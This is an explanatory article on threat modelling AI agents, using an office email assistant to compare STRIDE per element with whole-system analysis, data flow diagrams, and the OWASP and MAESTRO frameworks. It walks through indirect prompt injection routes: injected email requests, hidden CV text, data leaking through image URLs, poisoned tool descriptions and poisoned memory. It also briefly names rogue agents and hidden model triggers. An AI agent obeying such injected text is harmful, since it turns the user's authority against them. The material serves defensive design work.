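# Threat modelling AI agents: whole-system analysis and component-by-component enumeration

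## Threat modelling and what an AI agent adds to it

Threat modelling means working out, from a system's design, how someone could attack it. A team draws or describes the system, looks for ways it could go wrong, and decides what to change, ideally before writing much code. Microsoft has had written methods for this since 1999. They were developed for ordinary software, in which a programmer decides in advance what the program will do with its input.

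An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing and calling tools, reading the results and continuing until the task ends. Text that it reads can change what it does next. Reviewers can look for threats to such a system in two main ways. They can list what could happen to each component in turn, or they can follow content from where it enters the system to every action it can influence. The two methods do not always reveal the same threats.

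### The four questions

Adam Shostack, who used to run threat modelling for Microsoft's secure development programme, organises the work around four questions. *What is threat modeling?*, from the Threat Modeling Manifesto by fifteen practitioners including Shostack, lists almost the same four.

A team begins by asking "What are we working on?" The answer is usually a picture, often a data flow diagram, which shows outside parties, processes, data stores and the flows between them. An excerpt from Shostack's book, Packt's *How To Use This Book*, has an older wording, "What are you building?", and Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, explains why he dropped it. He thought "you" sounded like a consultant talking, and "building" suggested that the team had to analyse the whole product, including finished parts that are expensive to alter, when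 it would do better to examine what it is changing now. He concedes in a footnote that some practitioners worry about "compositional threats", which show up only when somebody looks at the system as a whole. He replies that as the view of a system gets larger, the team can act on a smaller share of the findings. Much of the argument about agents is about whether that reply still holds.

The next question is "What can go wrong?" The best-known aid to answering it is STRIDE, which Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) introduced in *The threats to our products*, a paper in Microsoft's internal journal. The acronym stands for six kinds of threat: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action that nobody can then trace), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. *20 Years of STRIDE*, from Shostack + Associates, credits the paper as the first to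 structure the search for threats.

Shostack gives four possible answers to "What are we going to do about it?": mitigate the risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it to someone else. Suppose an office assistant reads a user's email and can send replies. The team might mitigate the risk of a bad message by making the user confirm each one before it is sent, or eliminate the risk of bad messages to outside addresses by removing the assistant's ability to write to them. Shostack avoids asking how to "fix" a threat because the sensible response is sometimes to manage the risk or redesign the feature.

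The last question is "Did we do a good job?" A team can partly answer it by simply checking whether a diagram exists, whether the team found threats and filed them, and whether anyone then dealt with them. Over time, it can also see whether outside testers find fewer or milder problems than they used to.

The Threat Modeling Manifesto says that "Everyone" should threat model, and Microsoft's experience gives some support to this advice. In *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (2008), Shostack guessed that most people doing the work there had received at most two hours of training in the previous few years. Advice to "think like an attacker" meant nothing to many of them. He wanted a method that any competent engineer could follow, because experts are scarce and engineers who model their own system come to understand it better. Threat modelling produces a list of threats, which the team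 can treat as bugs, with the countermeasures as features to build. The team also records what it has decided not to do, and why.

### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The model sits inside an ordinary program, which Bolin calls the harness. With the office assistant in place of the coding agent, and a request to summarise the morning's messages, the loop runs like this:

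1. The harness assembles a prompt. It contains standing instructions, descriptions of the tools the model may call, and the user's request. Each message carries a role label, and in OpenAI's scheme the roles rank from system through developer and user down to assistant.
2. The harness sends the prompt to the model as a sequence of tokens, the numbered fragments of text that a model works on, and the model generates further tokens.
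3. Those tokens amount either to a message for the user, which ends the turn, or to a request for a tool call, such as opening the inbox.
4. If the model has requested a call, the harness carries it out and appends the result to the prompt. The inbox is now part of the text.
5. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats from the third step.

The model produces text, and the harness turns some of that text into actions, such as opening a mailbox. The prompt grows as the conversation continues. In Codex, each old prompt is an exact prefix of the next one, a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls, and the history carries over into the following turn. A message that the assistant opened at nine is still in the prompt at noon, unless the conversation has become so long that the harness has replaced it with a shorter version, which may still contain some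 of the message.

### Prompt injection

Suppose one of the morning's messages comes from a stranger and asks the assistant, among other things, to forward a contract to an outside address. The request enters the prompt with the rest of the inbox. If the model acts on it, the stranger has carried out a prompt injection, meaning that the model has followed text in the content it reads as if that text were an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a job candidate who hides a sentence in his CV to win approval from a recruiter's scoring system. The candidate has no access to the system and only writes something that it will later read. Security practitioners call this variant indirect prompt injection.

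Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into, say, a web form, and the database runs them. Programmers solved that problem with parameterised queries, in which the program fixes the structure of the query before inserting the user's input, so that the database cannot mistake the input for a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains why this solution does not carry over to language models. A parser can use SQL's grammar to tell code from data, but natural language has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. David C makes a similar point, writing that inside a language model there is only ever the "next token".

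Role labels help somewhat, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) counts labels, delimiters and written warnings as good engineering practice that falls short of a hard security boundary. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found part of the reason. They trained simple classifiers to identify roles from a model's internal activations, using identical passages under different role labels so that the classifiers could learn only from the effect of the labels. When they then applied the classifiers to text whose style and label disagreed, text that sounded like a user registered as a user's words even when it was labelled as tool output. The degree of confusion also predicted whether attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers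 measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most.

The single stream is a design choice, though, and *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) tests an alternative. It reports on two small open models, with four and seven billion parameters, each trained once in the usual way and once with the system prompt, the user's input and the model's response in separate streams. Fewer attacks succeeded against the separated versions on nearly every benchmark, with no special security training. That is encouraging, but some attacks still succeeded, and the models were small. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible, but only for architectures in which instructions and data share one representation and nothing enforces a separation between them. Claims that prompt injection can never be solved tend to omit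 this condition.

Within the usual design, resistance to prompt injection has improved greatly. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reported in June that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a body that publishes guidance on software security, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem". The next month, Anthropic published test results for its model Claude Opus 5. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes results showing that attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within fifteen. Within fifteen attempts, they succeeded 16.5% of the time against the best model from any other company and 43.9% of the time against one variant of GPT 5.6. *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* (The Decoder) reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in a separate set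 of 129 browser scenarios.

These numbers are low, but a reviewer should not treat them as zero. An attacker can write to a thousand assistants as easily as to one, and at a 0.2% success rate can expect about two successes if the benchmark resembles the attacks. So the reviewer does better to assume that an injection will sometimes work and to examine closely what the agent could then do.

### The confused deputy

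What the agent could then do depends on whose authority it holds, a problem much older than language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler kept usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so the operating system gave the compiler permission to write to that directory. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

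The user had no right to access that file, but the compiler did, and the user got the compiler to use that right for him. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the system and the user, with no way to specify which one to use for a given write. He also found it hard to say where the mistake lay, because the code that wrote the debugging output was correct at first and became wrong only when somebody later gave the compiler its extra permission. His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and authorises access to it. A user would give the compiler a capability for his own output file, but he could not give it one for the billing file because he would not have one.

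The office assistant is in the same position as the compiler. It has the user's authority over the mailbox, and it reads text from anyone who can send an email. David C thinks this is a better comparison than SQL injection, though he calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Designers can fix a compiler, but a language model receives everything as a single stream of text, in which nothing reliably ties a sentence to the authority of the person who wrote it. He therefore tells designers to use safeguards outside the model to limit what the system can do, and to consider not using a language model where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

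### Where agents differ from ordinary software

A reviewer of ordinary software can read the order of operations in the code. In an agent, the model picks the next call on each pass through the loop, based on what the prompt contains at that point. The reviewer knows which tools exist but not which sequence of calls will run, so must consider sequences that no developer planned.

The content an agent reads can also act as an instruction, whereas a conventional mail program displays a message the same way whatever it means. In *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, written for the security firm NCC Group, Brauchler (2024) therefore concludes that designers should treat the model as a potential attacker and deny it anything they would deny an attacker, especially where it handles untrusted data. Taken literally, this rule would prohibit the office assistant, which is useful only because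 it reads private mail alongside messages from strangers. The rule is still useful for reviewing a design, because it stops a team from counting the model's good behaviour as a security control.

Many agents also keep a memory from one session to the next, such as notes on a user's preferences. Schneider (2026), in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, warns that an attacker who gets something into those notes can influence sessions that begin long after the original message has gone. Ordinary databases store hostile content too, but an agent can treat a sentence in its memory as an instruction each time it reads it, and by then the sentence may look like something the user once asked for.

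### Two ways of looking for threats

In per-component enumeration, a reviewer goes through the outside parties, processes, data stores and flows in the diagram one at a time and asks a fixed set of questions about what can go wrong with each. Microsoft's version is called "STRIDE per element". Shostack explains that the company wanted a more structured method than brainstorming, which may suit experts but leaves doubt about whether the list is complete and whether a second team would produce the same one. Past flaws show that particular kinds of threat cluster around particular kinds of component, so someone with little security training can work through the diagram and be reasonably confident of finding the important threats.

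In whole-system analysis, a reviewer picks a place where content enters and follows it through the model, the tools and the memory to the actions it can influence. The reviewer asks where hostile content could get in, what it could set off, and how far it could spread. Some reviewers walk through scenarios, while others label data and carry the labels along the flows. Kohnfelder and Garg already noted in 1999 that one minor break-in can lead to another until the damage is serious. Schneider argues that agents make this concern pressing, and his main example is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that a review of each component could have missed. He recommends following paths through the system in addition to using STRIDE.

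## Drawing the agent: parts, flows and trust boundaries

Per-component enumeration and whole-system analysis both begin with a drawing of the system. If the drawing lacks a part or a flow, both methods will probably miss the threats that depend on it. The drawing is usually a data flow diagram, a format that dates from the 1970s, well before security reviewers adopted it. O'Reilly's *Modeling Systems* notes that there is no formal standard for the diagram's shapes, although many drawing packages follow a convention.

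### The notation

A data flow diagram has four basic elements. *Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling* (Liebl, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) describes outside parties as people or code beyond the team's control, and a process as any running code. A data store is anything that keeps data, such as a file or a database, and a flow is an arrow connecting two of the other elements. Security reviewers later added the trust boundary, a line marking where data passes between parts with different privileges or owners.

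The diagram uses so few symbols that people who know little about software engineering can take part in the review. In *Security Threat Modeling*, Sion, Yskout and colleagues (2020) count this among the diagram's strengths, along with the option to draw a process coarsely at first and split it into smaller ones later.

### The office assistant

The office assistant has one user, an employee of a company. It answers questions about the user's mail and the company's files, looks things up on the web, sends email and keeps notes from one session to the next. It acts without asking the user for confirmation.

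A team drawing it can start with whatever it does not control. That gives three outside parties: the user, outside correspondents and public websites. Next comes the running code, in five processes:

- The agent is the language model together with the harness that runs its loop.
- The mail connector receives and sends messages, and reads and writes the mailbox.
- The file search finds passages in the company's files.
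- The web fetcher retrieves any page whose address the agent supplies.
- The chat window takes the user's requests and displays the answers, including any images.

The three stores are the mailbox, the company files and the agent's memory. The team then draws the flows, with a separate arrow for each direction because the risks differ. A request to a website may send out the company's data, and the page that comes back may contain a stranger's instructions.

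| Flow | From | To | What it carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User | Chat window | Requests |
| 2 | Chat window | User | Answers and images |
| 3 | Chat window | Agent | The user's requests |
| 4 | Agent | Chat window | The text of answers |
| 5 | Chat window | Public websites | Requests for images that an answer links to |
| 6 | Outside correspondents | Mail connector | Incoming messages |
| 7 | Mail connector | Outside correspondents | Outgoing messages |
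| 8 | Mail connector | Mailbox | Messages to store |
| 9 | Mailbox | Mail connector | Stored messages |
| 10 | Mail connector | Agent | Messages the agent has asked for |
| 11 | Agent | Mail connector | Mail searches and messages to send |
| 12 | Agent | File search | Search terms |
| 13 | File search | Agent | Matching passages |
| 14 | Company files | File search | File contents |
| 15 | Agent | Web fetcher | Addresses to retrieve |
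| 16 | Web fetcher | Agent | The text of pages |
| 17 | Web fetcher | Public websites | Requests for pages |
| 18 | Public websites | Web fetcher | Pages |
| 19 | Agent | Memory | Notes to keep |
| 20 | Memory | Agent | Saved notes |

Tracing an ordinary task through such a drawing is an easy way to check it. If the user asks for a summary of the morning's messages, the request goes through the chat window to the agent (1, 3), which asks the mail connector for the messages (11). The connector reads them from the mailbox and passes them to the agent (9, 10), and the summary goes back to the user (4, 2). If any step has no arrow, the drawing is incomplete.

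The drawing simplifies two flows. File search only reads, so a single arrow joins it to the company files. Websites also return images to the chat window, but the drawing shows only the request because the images appear on the screen and never enter the prompt. A company that rented its model from another firm would also have to add that firm as an outside party.

Published designs have much the same parts. The reference agent in *SoK* (2026) has a model, tools, memory and a repeating loop, plus the ability to message other agents and an optional planner that breaks the goal into steps. Real systems can be larger. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) diagrammed a small company's system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports. The system has 2 outside parties, 10 processes, 7 stores and 27 flows,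 for a total of 46 components, compared with 31 in the office assistant.

### Where the trust boundaries go

Reviewers use trust boundaries in conflicting ways. Sion and colleagues found three meanings: a change in privilege, an assumption about which parts an attacker can reach, and a statement about where the software runs. In their example, a hospital sends records to a cloud service. The lines around the hospital and the cloud show where things run, while a line inside the cloud marks a different level of privilege. A reader who confuses these meanings may put a safeguard in the wrong place.

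It therefore helps to label each trust boundary with the reason for it. The office assistant needs two boundaries. One separates the company's system from the three outside parties, because the company does not control them. Seven flows cross this boundary.

The other trust boundary goes around the agent and its memory, and eight flows cross it. It separates the agent from its tools because they differ in privilege. The mail connector and file search can log in to private systems, whereas the agent reads text from strangers and, on Brauchler's advice, the team should not rely on it to behave as intended. *ToolMinimize* (2026) also puts a boundary between an agent and its tools, but its reason is that a tool's operator may be a separate organisation with its own data policies. That reason does not apply here, since the company runs all three tools itself.

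Some designers would also draw a trust boundary inside the agent. *Silent Egress* (2026) treats the code that assembles the prompt as the boundary, because the user's instructions and text from the web merge into one sequence there. This fairly describes where the problem starts, but a line drawn there could mislead a reviewer into thinking that something keeps the two kinds of text apart.

The other five flows cross no boundary, and all of them run to or from a store. A reviewer who looks only at boundary crossings will skip them, even though they can carry content from outside. A stranger's email, for example, crosses the outer boundary once, when it arrives, then moves between the mailbox and the mail connector just as a colleague's message would.

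### What the drawing leaves out

People tend to leave parts out of a diagram when the notation has no symbol for them. Liebl and colleagues asked 26 students, in two groups, to find threats to a wearable voice assistant that also monitors health. One group used ordinary data flow diagrams. The other had two extra symbols, one for parts that touch the physical world, such as microphones, and one for communication interfaces, such as Wi-Fi. In the group using ordinary diagrams, 58% did not draw the microphone and nobody drew the battery.

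The group with the extra symbols found an average of 49.9 relevant attack scenarios, against 27.3 for the other group. Almost all of the difference came from the new symbols, since the standard ones accounted for 27.9 of the first group's scenarios. The comparison somewhat favoured the new notation, because its ready-made shapes for items such as the microphone must have reminded students to draw them. Even so, the students found few threats to parts they had not drawn.

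In an agent, **tool descriptions** are one equivalent of the microphone. The model reads them as part of the prompt, so whoever writes one can influence the agent before anyone has called the tool. In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied this in programs that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting assistants to tools. The tool's server sends the description to the program, which passes it to the model. Five of the seven programs they tested did no static validation of the descriptions, and users seldom see the full text while the agent is working.

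None of the office assistant's 20 flows is labelled "tool description". The team should record who writes each tool description and who can change it later. The methods designed for AI systems may not prompt a team to do this. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tried three of them on the email system and found no supply-chain threats (threats that arrive through somebody else's component) with any of the three. They observe that none of the methods had symbols for such components. This was a single case, but it fits what happened with the microphone.

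**Images that the display loads** are easy to miss because a chat window appears only to receive data. If the agent's answer contains the web address of an image, the chat window requests the image to show it. The website receives the whole address, including any private text that the model has put into it. The agent has called no tool, so a safeguard that inspects tool calls would not catch this. The office assistant's drawing therefore has an arrow from the chat window to public websites (5). *Silent Egress* similarly draws outbound network access as a separate component.

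An arrow also does not show **whose credentials a tool uses**. File search could log in as the user, or it could use a service account that can open every file in the company. Both designs look the same in the drawing, but with the service account, the user could ask the assistant for salary records they have no right to open. This is Hardy's confused deputy again. In the office assistant, the mail connector and file search both log in as the user, and the web fetcher does not log in at all. Using the user's credentials limits the damage only partly. The email assistant in *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) also acts with the user's credentials and authority, which are enough to reach the private data that an attacker wants.

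The last omission is **who can write to each store**. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) distinguishes tools that read data managed by the mail program, such as contacts and drafts, from tools that read data outsiders can influence. By that test the mailbox is two stores, because only the user and the assistant write drafts, but anyone with the address can add to the inbox. Employees write the company files, though one may have saved a document from a supplier.

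Memory is harder to classify. In *MemLineage* (2026), the program running the agent can write an entry at the user's request, the agent can decide to save something itself, and other agents or tools may also have permission to write. Only the agent writes to the office assistant's memory, but it does so after reading mail and web pages, so the "who can write" column should list anyone whose text the agent has read.

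Sion and colleagues attribute part of this trouble to the notation. A data flow diagram cannot show which data is sensitive, or whether a program treats data as data or as code. They give SQL injection as an example of what can result. In a drawing of an agent, every arrow into the model lacks this distinction between data and code.

They want a richer language made for threat modelling but concede that it would be harder to adopt. Theirs is a position paper with no experiment behind it. In *Contextualisation of Data Flow Diagrams for Security Analysis*, Faily, Scandariato and colleagues (2020), including Sion and Shostack, worry that extra symbols would spoil the diagram's simplicity. They prefer to keep it plain and use it alongside other models of the system, and in a pilot they found flows of untrustworthy data that way. For a system as small as the office assistant, a plain drawing with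 a page of notes on these four omissions should be enough.

### Whether diagrams help

Data flow diagrams have less evidence behind them than their popularity suggests. The best result in their favour comes from Schneider, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues (2024), in *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis*. They gave 24 master's students two Java applications, each made up of many small services, in sessions a week apart. Students had the source code and a written description in both sessions, and a diagram in only one. The six tasks included listing the services that a given service connected to and saying whether those connections were encrypted.

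With the diagram, students scored an average of 6.75 out of 9, against 4.79 without it, a 41% improvement (p = 0.0025). They took about the same time, and they were no better at pointing to the code that proved their answers. The diagrams carried notes on security features, which may account for some of the gain. But the biggest improvement was in listing connections, for which arrows alone would be enough. The average score there doubled from 0.875 to 1.75 out of 2. The study did not solve the problem of how to show that a safeguard is missing. For example, the office assistant never asks for confirmation, but its diagram doesn't show this.

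Diagrams have helped less when people have to decide whether a proposed threat is real. In *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 98 students in two countries a list that mixed real threats with invented ones. Students who also had a sequence diagram, which shows the order in which parts exchange messages, considered the data flow diagram more useful, but it had no significant effect on how well they told real threats from invented ones. In her slides, *Security Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment*, Mbaka (2025) describes performance with and without the data flow diagram as statistically equivalent.

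She also reports a follow-up experiment in which one group had a data flow diagram, one had advice from a language model, one had both and one had neither. The extra material did not help. The experiment's plan, *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024), specified GPT-3.5 as the source of the advice, so the finding about language model advice may not hold for current models.

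One of the plan's invented threats suggests why the diagram made no difference. In it, an attacker with no privileges submits code to a GitHub repository. The students were supposed to reject this threat because the repository's owner can set rules that block such changes. A plain data flow diagram can show that the attacker can reach the repository, but it has no symbol for those rules.

So a diagram seems to help people see what connects to what, but to be of little use in judging whether an attack would get past the safeguards. Both groups of researchers gave students finished diagrams of conventional software. Neither measured what a team learns by drawing its own diagram, which requires asking, for example, whether the chat window loads images and which account file search uses.

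## Listing threats component by component

Once a team has drawn its system, it can start on STRIDE per element, a method Microsoft created in the 2000s for its own developers. Several groups have since written threat lists and methods for AI agents, most of which extend STRIDE or try to fill its gaps.

### STRIDE per element

Each STRIDE category describes the loss of a property that a secure system should have. *STRIDE chart* (Shostack, 2007) matches each category to its property. For example, spoofing breaks authentication and tampering breaks integrity. But some categories don't apply to some kinds of component, and Microsoft took a while to notice this. According to *Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling*, a Microsoft developer's blog post, teams used to hold a big meeting and ask about every category for every part of the diagram, which proved too haphazard.

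They then worked out which questions to drop. A store just holds data and has no privileges of its own, so there are none to elevate. An outside party may be a human being, whom somebody can impersonate and who can deny having done something, but it is odd to speak of tampering with a person. That left this table:

| Threat | Property it breaks | Outside parties | Processes | Flows | Stores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
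| Spoofing | Authentication | Yes | Yes | | |
| Tampering | Integrity | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Yes | Yes | | Logs only |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Denial of service | Availability | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | | Yes | | |

Microsoft's writers differed on whether repudiation applies to data stores. The blog post includes it for all of them, while *Threat Modeling*, by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, includes it for none. Shostack limits it to logs, which seems right, because someone who can delete or flood a log can then deny what they did.

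The procedure is simple enough to start on the day a team learns it:

1. Pick a component and find its type in the table.
2. For each category marked "Yes", ask how somebody could do this to this component in this system.
3. Write down the threat, or the reason why it does not matter here.
4. Decide what to do about each threat that does matter.
5. Move on to the next component, and stop when every question has an answer.

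Hernan and colleagues would spend more time on a flow from the internet than on one between two parts of the same server. They also tell readers not to get "too caught up" in tracing what one threat might lead to. That is sensible advice for finishing the list, but in an agent the damage often comes from what a threat leads to.

The table is based on an unpublished analysis of past flaws by two Microsoft engineers, Shawn Hernan and Michael Howard. It focuses on the kinds of problem for which Microsoft issues updates, and Shostack does not claim that it applies everywhere. He suggests that other organisations might extend or replace it. A company worried about privacy, for example, could add information disclosure by outside parties. The analysis also predates language models, so a blank cell is weak evidence that an agent is safe from that threat.

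### The office assistant's 105 questions

The office assistant has three outside parties, five processes, 20 flows and three stores, none of which is a log. The table therefore gives

The total is 3 × 2 + 5 × 6 + 20 × 3 + 3 × 3 = 6 + 30 + 60 + 9 = 105 questions.

More than half of the questions concern flows. The email system that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues diagrammed has 46 components and would produce 166 questions, counted the same way. Shostack says a typical diagram at Microsoft has between 10 and 150 components. One with 150, and the same mix of component types as the office assistant's, would produce about 500 questions.

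Six of the office assistant's questions follow, one from each category, with answers that a team might reach.

*Could somebody pose as an outside correspondent? (Spoofing, outside party)* Yes, because the sender of an email supplies the name and address in its "From" line. Mail systems can check whether a message came from the domain it names, but this does not catch an address at a similar-looking domain. A user might notice the odd spelling, but the agent may report only that the finance director has written and wants a reply by noon. The team decides that the mail connector should reject messages that fail the domain check and mark the others as internal or external before the agent reads them.

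*Could somebody alter a page on its way from a public website to the web fetcher?* (Tampering, flow 18.) This would be difficult if the fetcher accepts only encrypted connections and checks each site's certificate. The team confirms that it does both and records that no action is needed. This answer is correct, but it covers only changes made in transit. A site's owner can put anything on the page, and that does not count as tampering.

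*Could somebody deny an action that the agent carried out?* (Repudiation, process) Yes, because the assistant sends mail from the user's account without asking for confirmation. If a competitor receives a contract from that account, the user may say "I didn't send that email" (one of the examples in Shostack's chart) and may be telling the truth. The mailbox keeps a copy of the message, but nothing records which request or text led the agent to send it.

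The team therefore adds a log in which the harness records each request, tool call and result. The harness should do this because the model's own account of what happened could be wrong. The log is a new store, so all four store questions apply to it, and the flow into it adds three more, bringing the total to at least 112. One new question is whether an attacker could flood the log with entries, a risk the Microsoft post mentions.

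The mail connector is a process, and one threat to check for is information disclosure, where it reveals something it should keep private. The connector holds a token, a string of characters that lets it log in as the user. Suppose a developer checks the code and finds that when a call fails, the connector returns the whole request to the agent as an error message, including the token. The token is now in the prompt, and the agent could repeat it in an answer or an email. The developer removes the token from the error messages and makes it expire quickly, so that a stolen copy soon stops working.

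*Could somebody overload the agent?* (Denial of service, process) Anyone who has the user's address can send hundreds of long messages, and the agent would read them all if asked to summarise the morning's mail. The user would have to wait, and the company would pay for every token. The harness may also have to shorten the prompt, which could remove details of the genuine messages. The team limits how much mail the agent reads for one request and how many tool calls it can make.

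For elevation of privilege, the team asks whether somebody could use the file search process to open files they have no right to see. Nobody could, because file search logs in as the user and can open only what the user can. The team records this reason with the answer so that, if a colleague later switches file search to a service account, they can see why the answer is now wrong.

Four of the six questions uncovered problems to fix, and finding them required no knowledge of how language models work. This is a good reason to do the exercise, because an agent is also an ordinary program with logins, limits and records to manage.

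### STRIDE per interaction

A reviewer can also apply the same six categories to pairs of components. In STRIDE per interaction, the reviewer takes a flow and the components at both ends, such as "the agent sends an address to the web fetcher", and considers what could go wrong.

The fullest case for this comes from privacy engineering. *Interaction-based Privacy Threat Elicitation*, by Sion, Wuyts and colleagues, works with LINDDUN, a privacy threat method modelled on STRIDE. It argues that someone who examines a database in isolation may notice that its results identify people but miss that the queries identify whoever is asking. They may also spend time on a threat that cannot arise, such as a store revealing that a record exists when no data ever leaves the store, or write up the same threat three times, at the source, on the flow and at the destination.

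The office assistant illustrates the difference. Its agent has five outgoing flows, to the chat window, the mail connector, file search, the web fetcher and its memory. With STRIDE per element, the reviewer asks once whether the agent could disclose information, and may think only of the answers on the user's screen. The reviewer using STRIDE per interaction asks this about each flow, and is more likely to notice that a web address can contain private text.

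Working by interaction is more complex. The analyst examines 20 interactions instead of 31 components, but each one takes longer, and Sion and colleagues cite reports that the method produces more threats. Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, note that its table is larger and quote Shostack's opinion that the method is "too complex to use without a reference chart handy". Software can do much of the looking up, and Microsoft's free Threat Modeling Tool works by interaction.

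An interaction still contains only one flow, but a stranger's email travels along four (6, 8, 9 and 10) before the agent reads it, so the reviewer never examines the stranger and the agent together.

### Lists made for agents

A team can also start from threats that other people have already collected. The most detailed collection for agents is OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), which contains 17 threats, numbered T1 to T17. To find the ones that matter, the analyst answers six questions about the agent:

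| Question | Threats to consider if the answer is yes | Office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent work out its own steps? | Goal manipulation, misaligned behaviour, untraceable actions | Yes |
| Does it rely on stored memory? | Memory poisoning, cascading hallucinations | Yes |
| Does it act through tools? | Tool misuse, privilege compromise, resource overload, unexpected code execution, abuse of agent protocols, supply chain compromise | Yes |
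| Does it rely on authentication? | Identity spoofing | Yes |
| Does it need people to work with it? | Overwhelming the human reviewer, manipulating the user | Partly |
| Does it work with other agents? | Poisoned communication, rogue agents, human attacks on delegation between agents | No |

The answer to the fifth question is "partly". The office assistant never asks for approval, so there is no reviewer to overwhelm, but the user may still believe a doctored answer. In OWASP's example, injected text replaces a supplier's bank details with the attacker's, and the user pays the invoice.

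Some of these threats would never come up under STRIDE. One is a hallucination that the agent saves to memory and later treats as fact, because this may happen without a break-in. Others are familiar, such as resource overload, which is STRIDE's denial of service with more detail about what an agent can exhaust, including its quota of calls to an outside service.

OWASP also looks beyond single components. Its entry on tool misuse includes an attacker who gets a customer-service agent to extract valuable records with one tool and email them out with another. OWASP warns that an agent can combine tools in ways that get around restrictions each tool enforces correctly. A team reviewing an agent should worry about such combinations, but it has to work out for itself which ones its own tools allow. OWASP says it follows no specific methodology here and leaves readers to choose one.

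OWASP's taxonomy leaves out general application threats and most threats to retrieval, such as those to the office assistant's file search, because OWASP covers them in other lists. OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies the taxonomy to systems of several agents. In December 2025, OWASP also published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a shorter list that includes many of the same threats, such as goal hijacking, tool misuse and rogue agents. The Top 10 is useful for checking whether a finished review has missed a whole class of threat, but its categories are too broad to replace the review.

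MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains a different kind of catalogue called ATLAS. It describes attacks on AI systems as a series of steps, with common techniques for each. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) explains how a defender can take one of these attacks and, for each step, look for a weakness in the product that would make it possible. If every step is possible, the attack is a real concern for that product.

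For the office assistant, a team might start with an attack in which somebody plants text, gets the agent to read it and extracts a file. Following that attack takes the team across several components, which using the STRIDE table does not. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, who work at Intel, object that this approach requires the defender to inspect every part of the system and to go through the product again for each new attack. They are recommending their own method, but the objection is fair. A company that rents its model, for example, cannot inspect how the supplier trained it.

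### MAESTRO's seven layers

Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, considers STRIDE a good starting point that lacks categories for poisoned training data, agents that learn and agents that deal with one another. His framework, MAESTRO, divides an agent system into seven layers and supplies a list of threats for each. The middle column below matches the layers to the office assistant:

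| Layer | In the office assistant | One of the threats |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The language model | Hidden triggers in the model |
| 2. Data operations | Mailbox, company files and memory | Tampering with stored data |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The harness and the libraries it uses | Malicious code in a library |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The servers | An attacker moving from one machine to others |
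| 5. Evaluation and observability | The new log | Private data exposed through logs |
| 6. Security and compliance | Access rules throughout the system | Attacks that evade an AI security tool |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | The tools, the user and outside parties | Manipulation of the agent into misusing its tools |

The analyst first sorts the system into these layers and lists the threats to each one. They then look for threats that cross layers, rank all the threats by likelihood and impact, plan mitigations, put them in place and keep monitoring.

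Sorting the office assistant into layers is useful in itself. The drawing shows the agent as a single process, but MAESTRO puts the model in Layer 1 and the harness in Layer 3, which prompts the team to consider who trained the model and who wrote the libraries. Working through Layer 5 would have led the team to notice the missing log. Layer 6 is less useful here because most of the threats Huang lists there concern AI agents that do security work, and the office assistant has no such agents.

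MAESTRO's cross-layer step moves from single components to threats that span several layers. Huang gives the example of an attacker who breaks into the infrastructure (Layer 4), plants data in the agent's store (Layer 2) and so corrupts the next version of the model (Layer 1). He names five kinds of cross-layer threat: supply chain attacks, lateral movement, privilege escalation, data leakage and misaligned goals that spread from one agent to another.

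His instructions for finding them are very short, however. He tells the analyst to examine the interactions between layers and consider how a weakness in one could affect others. Seven layers make 21 pairs, and Huang does not explain where to begin or when to stop. The mail connector and the web fetcher also both fit best in Layer 7, so someone looking for threats between layers might never consider the two tools together.

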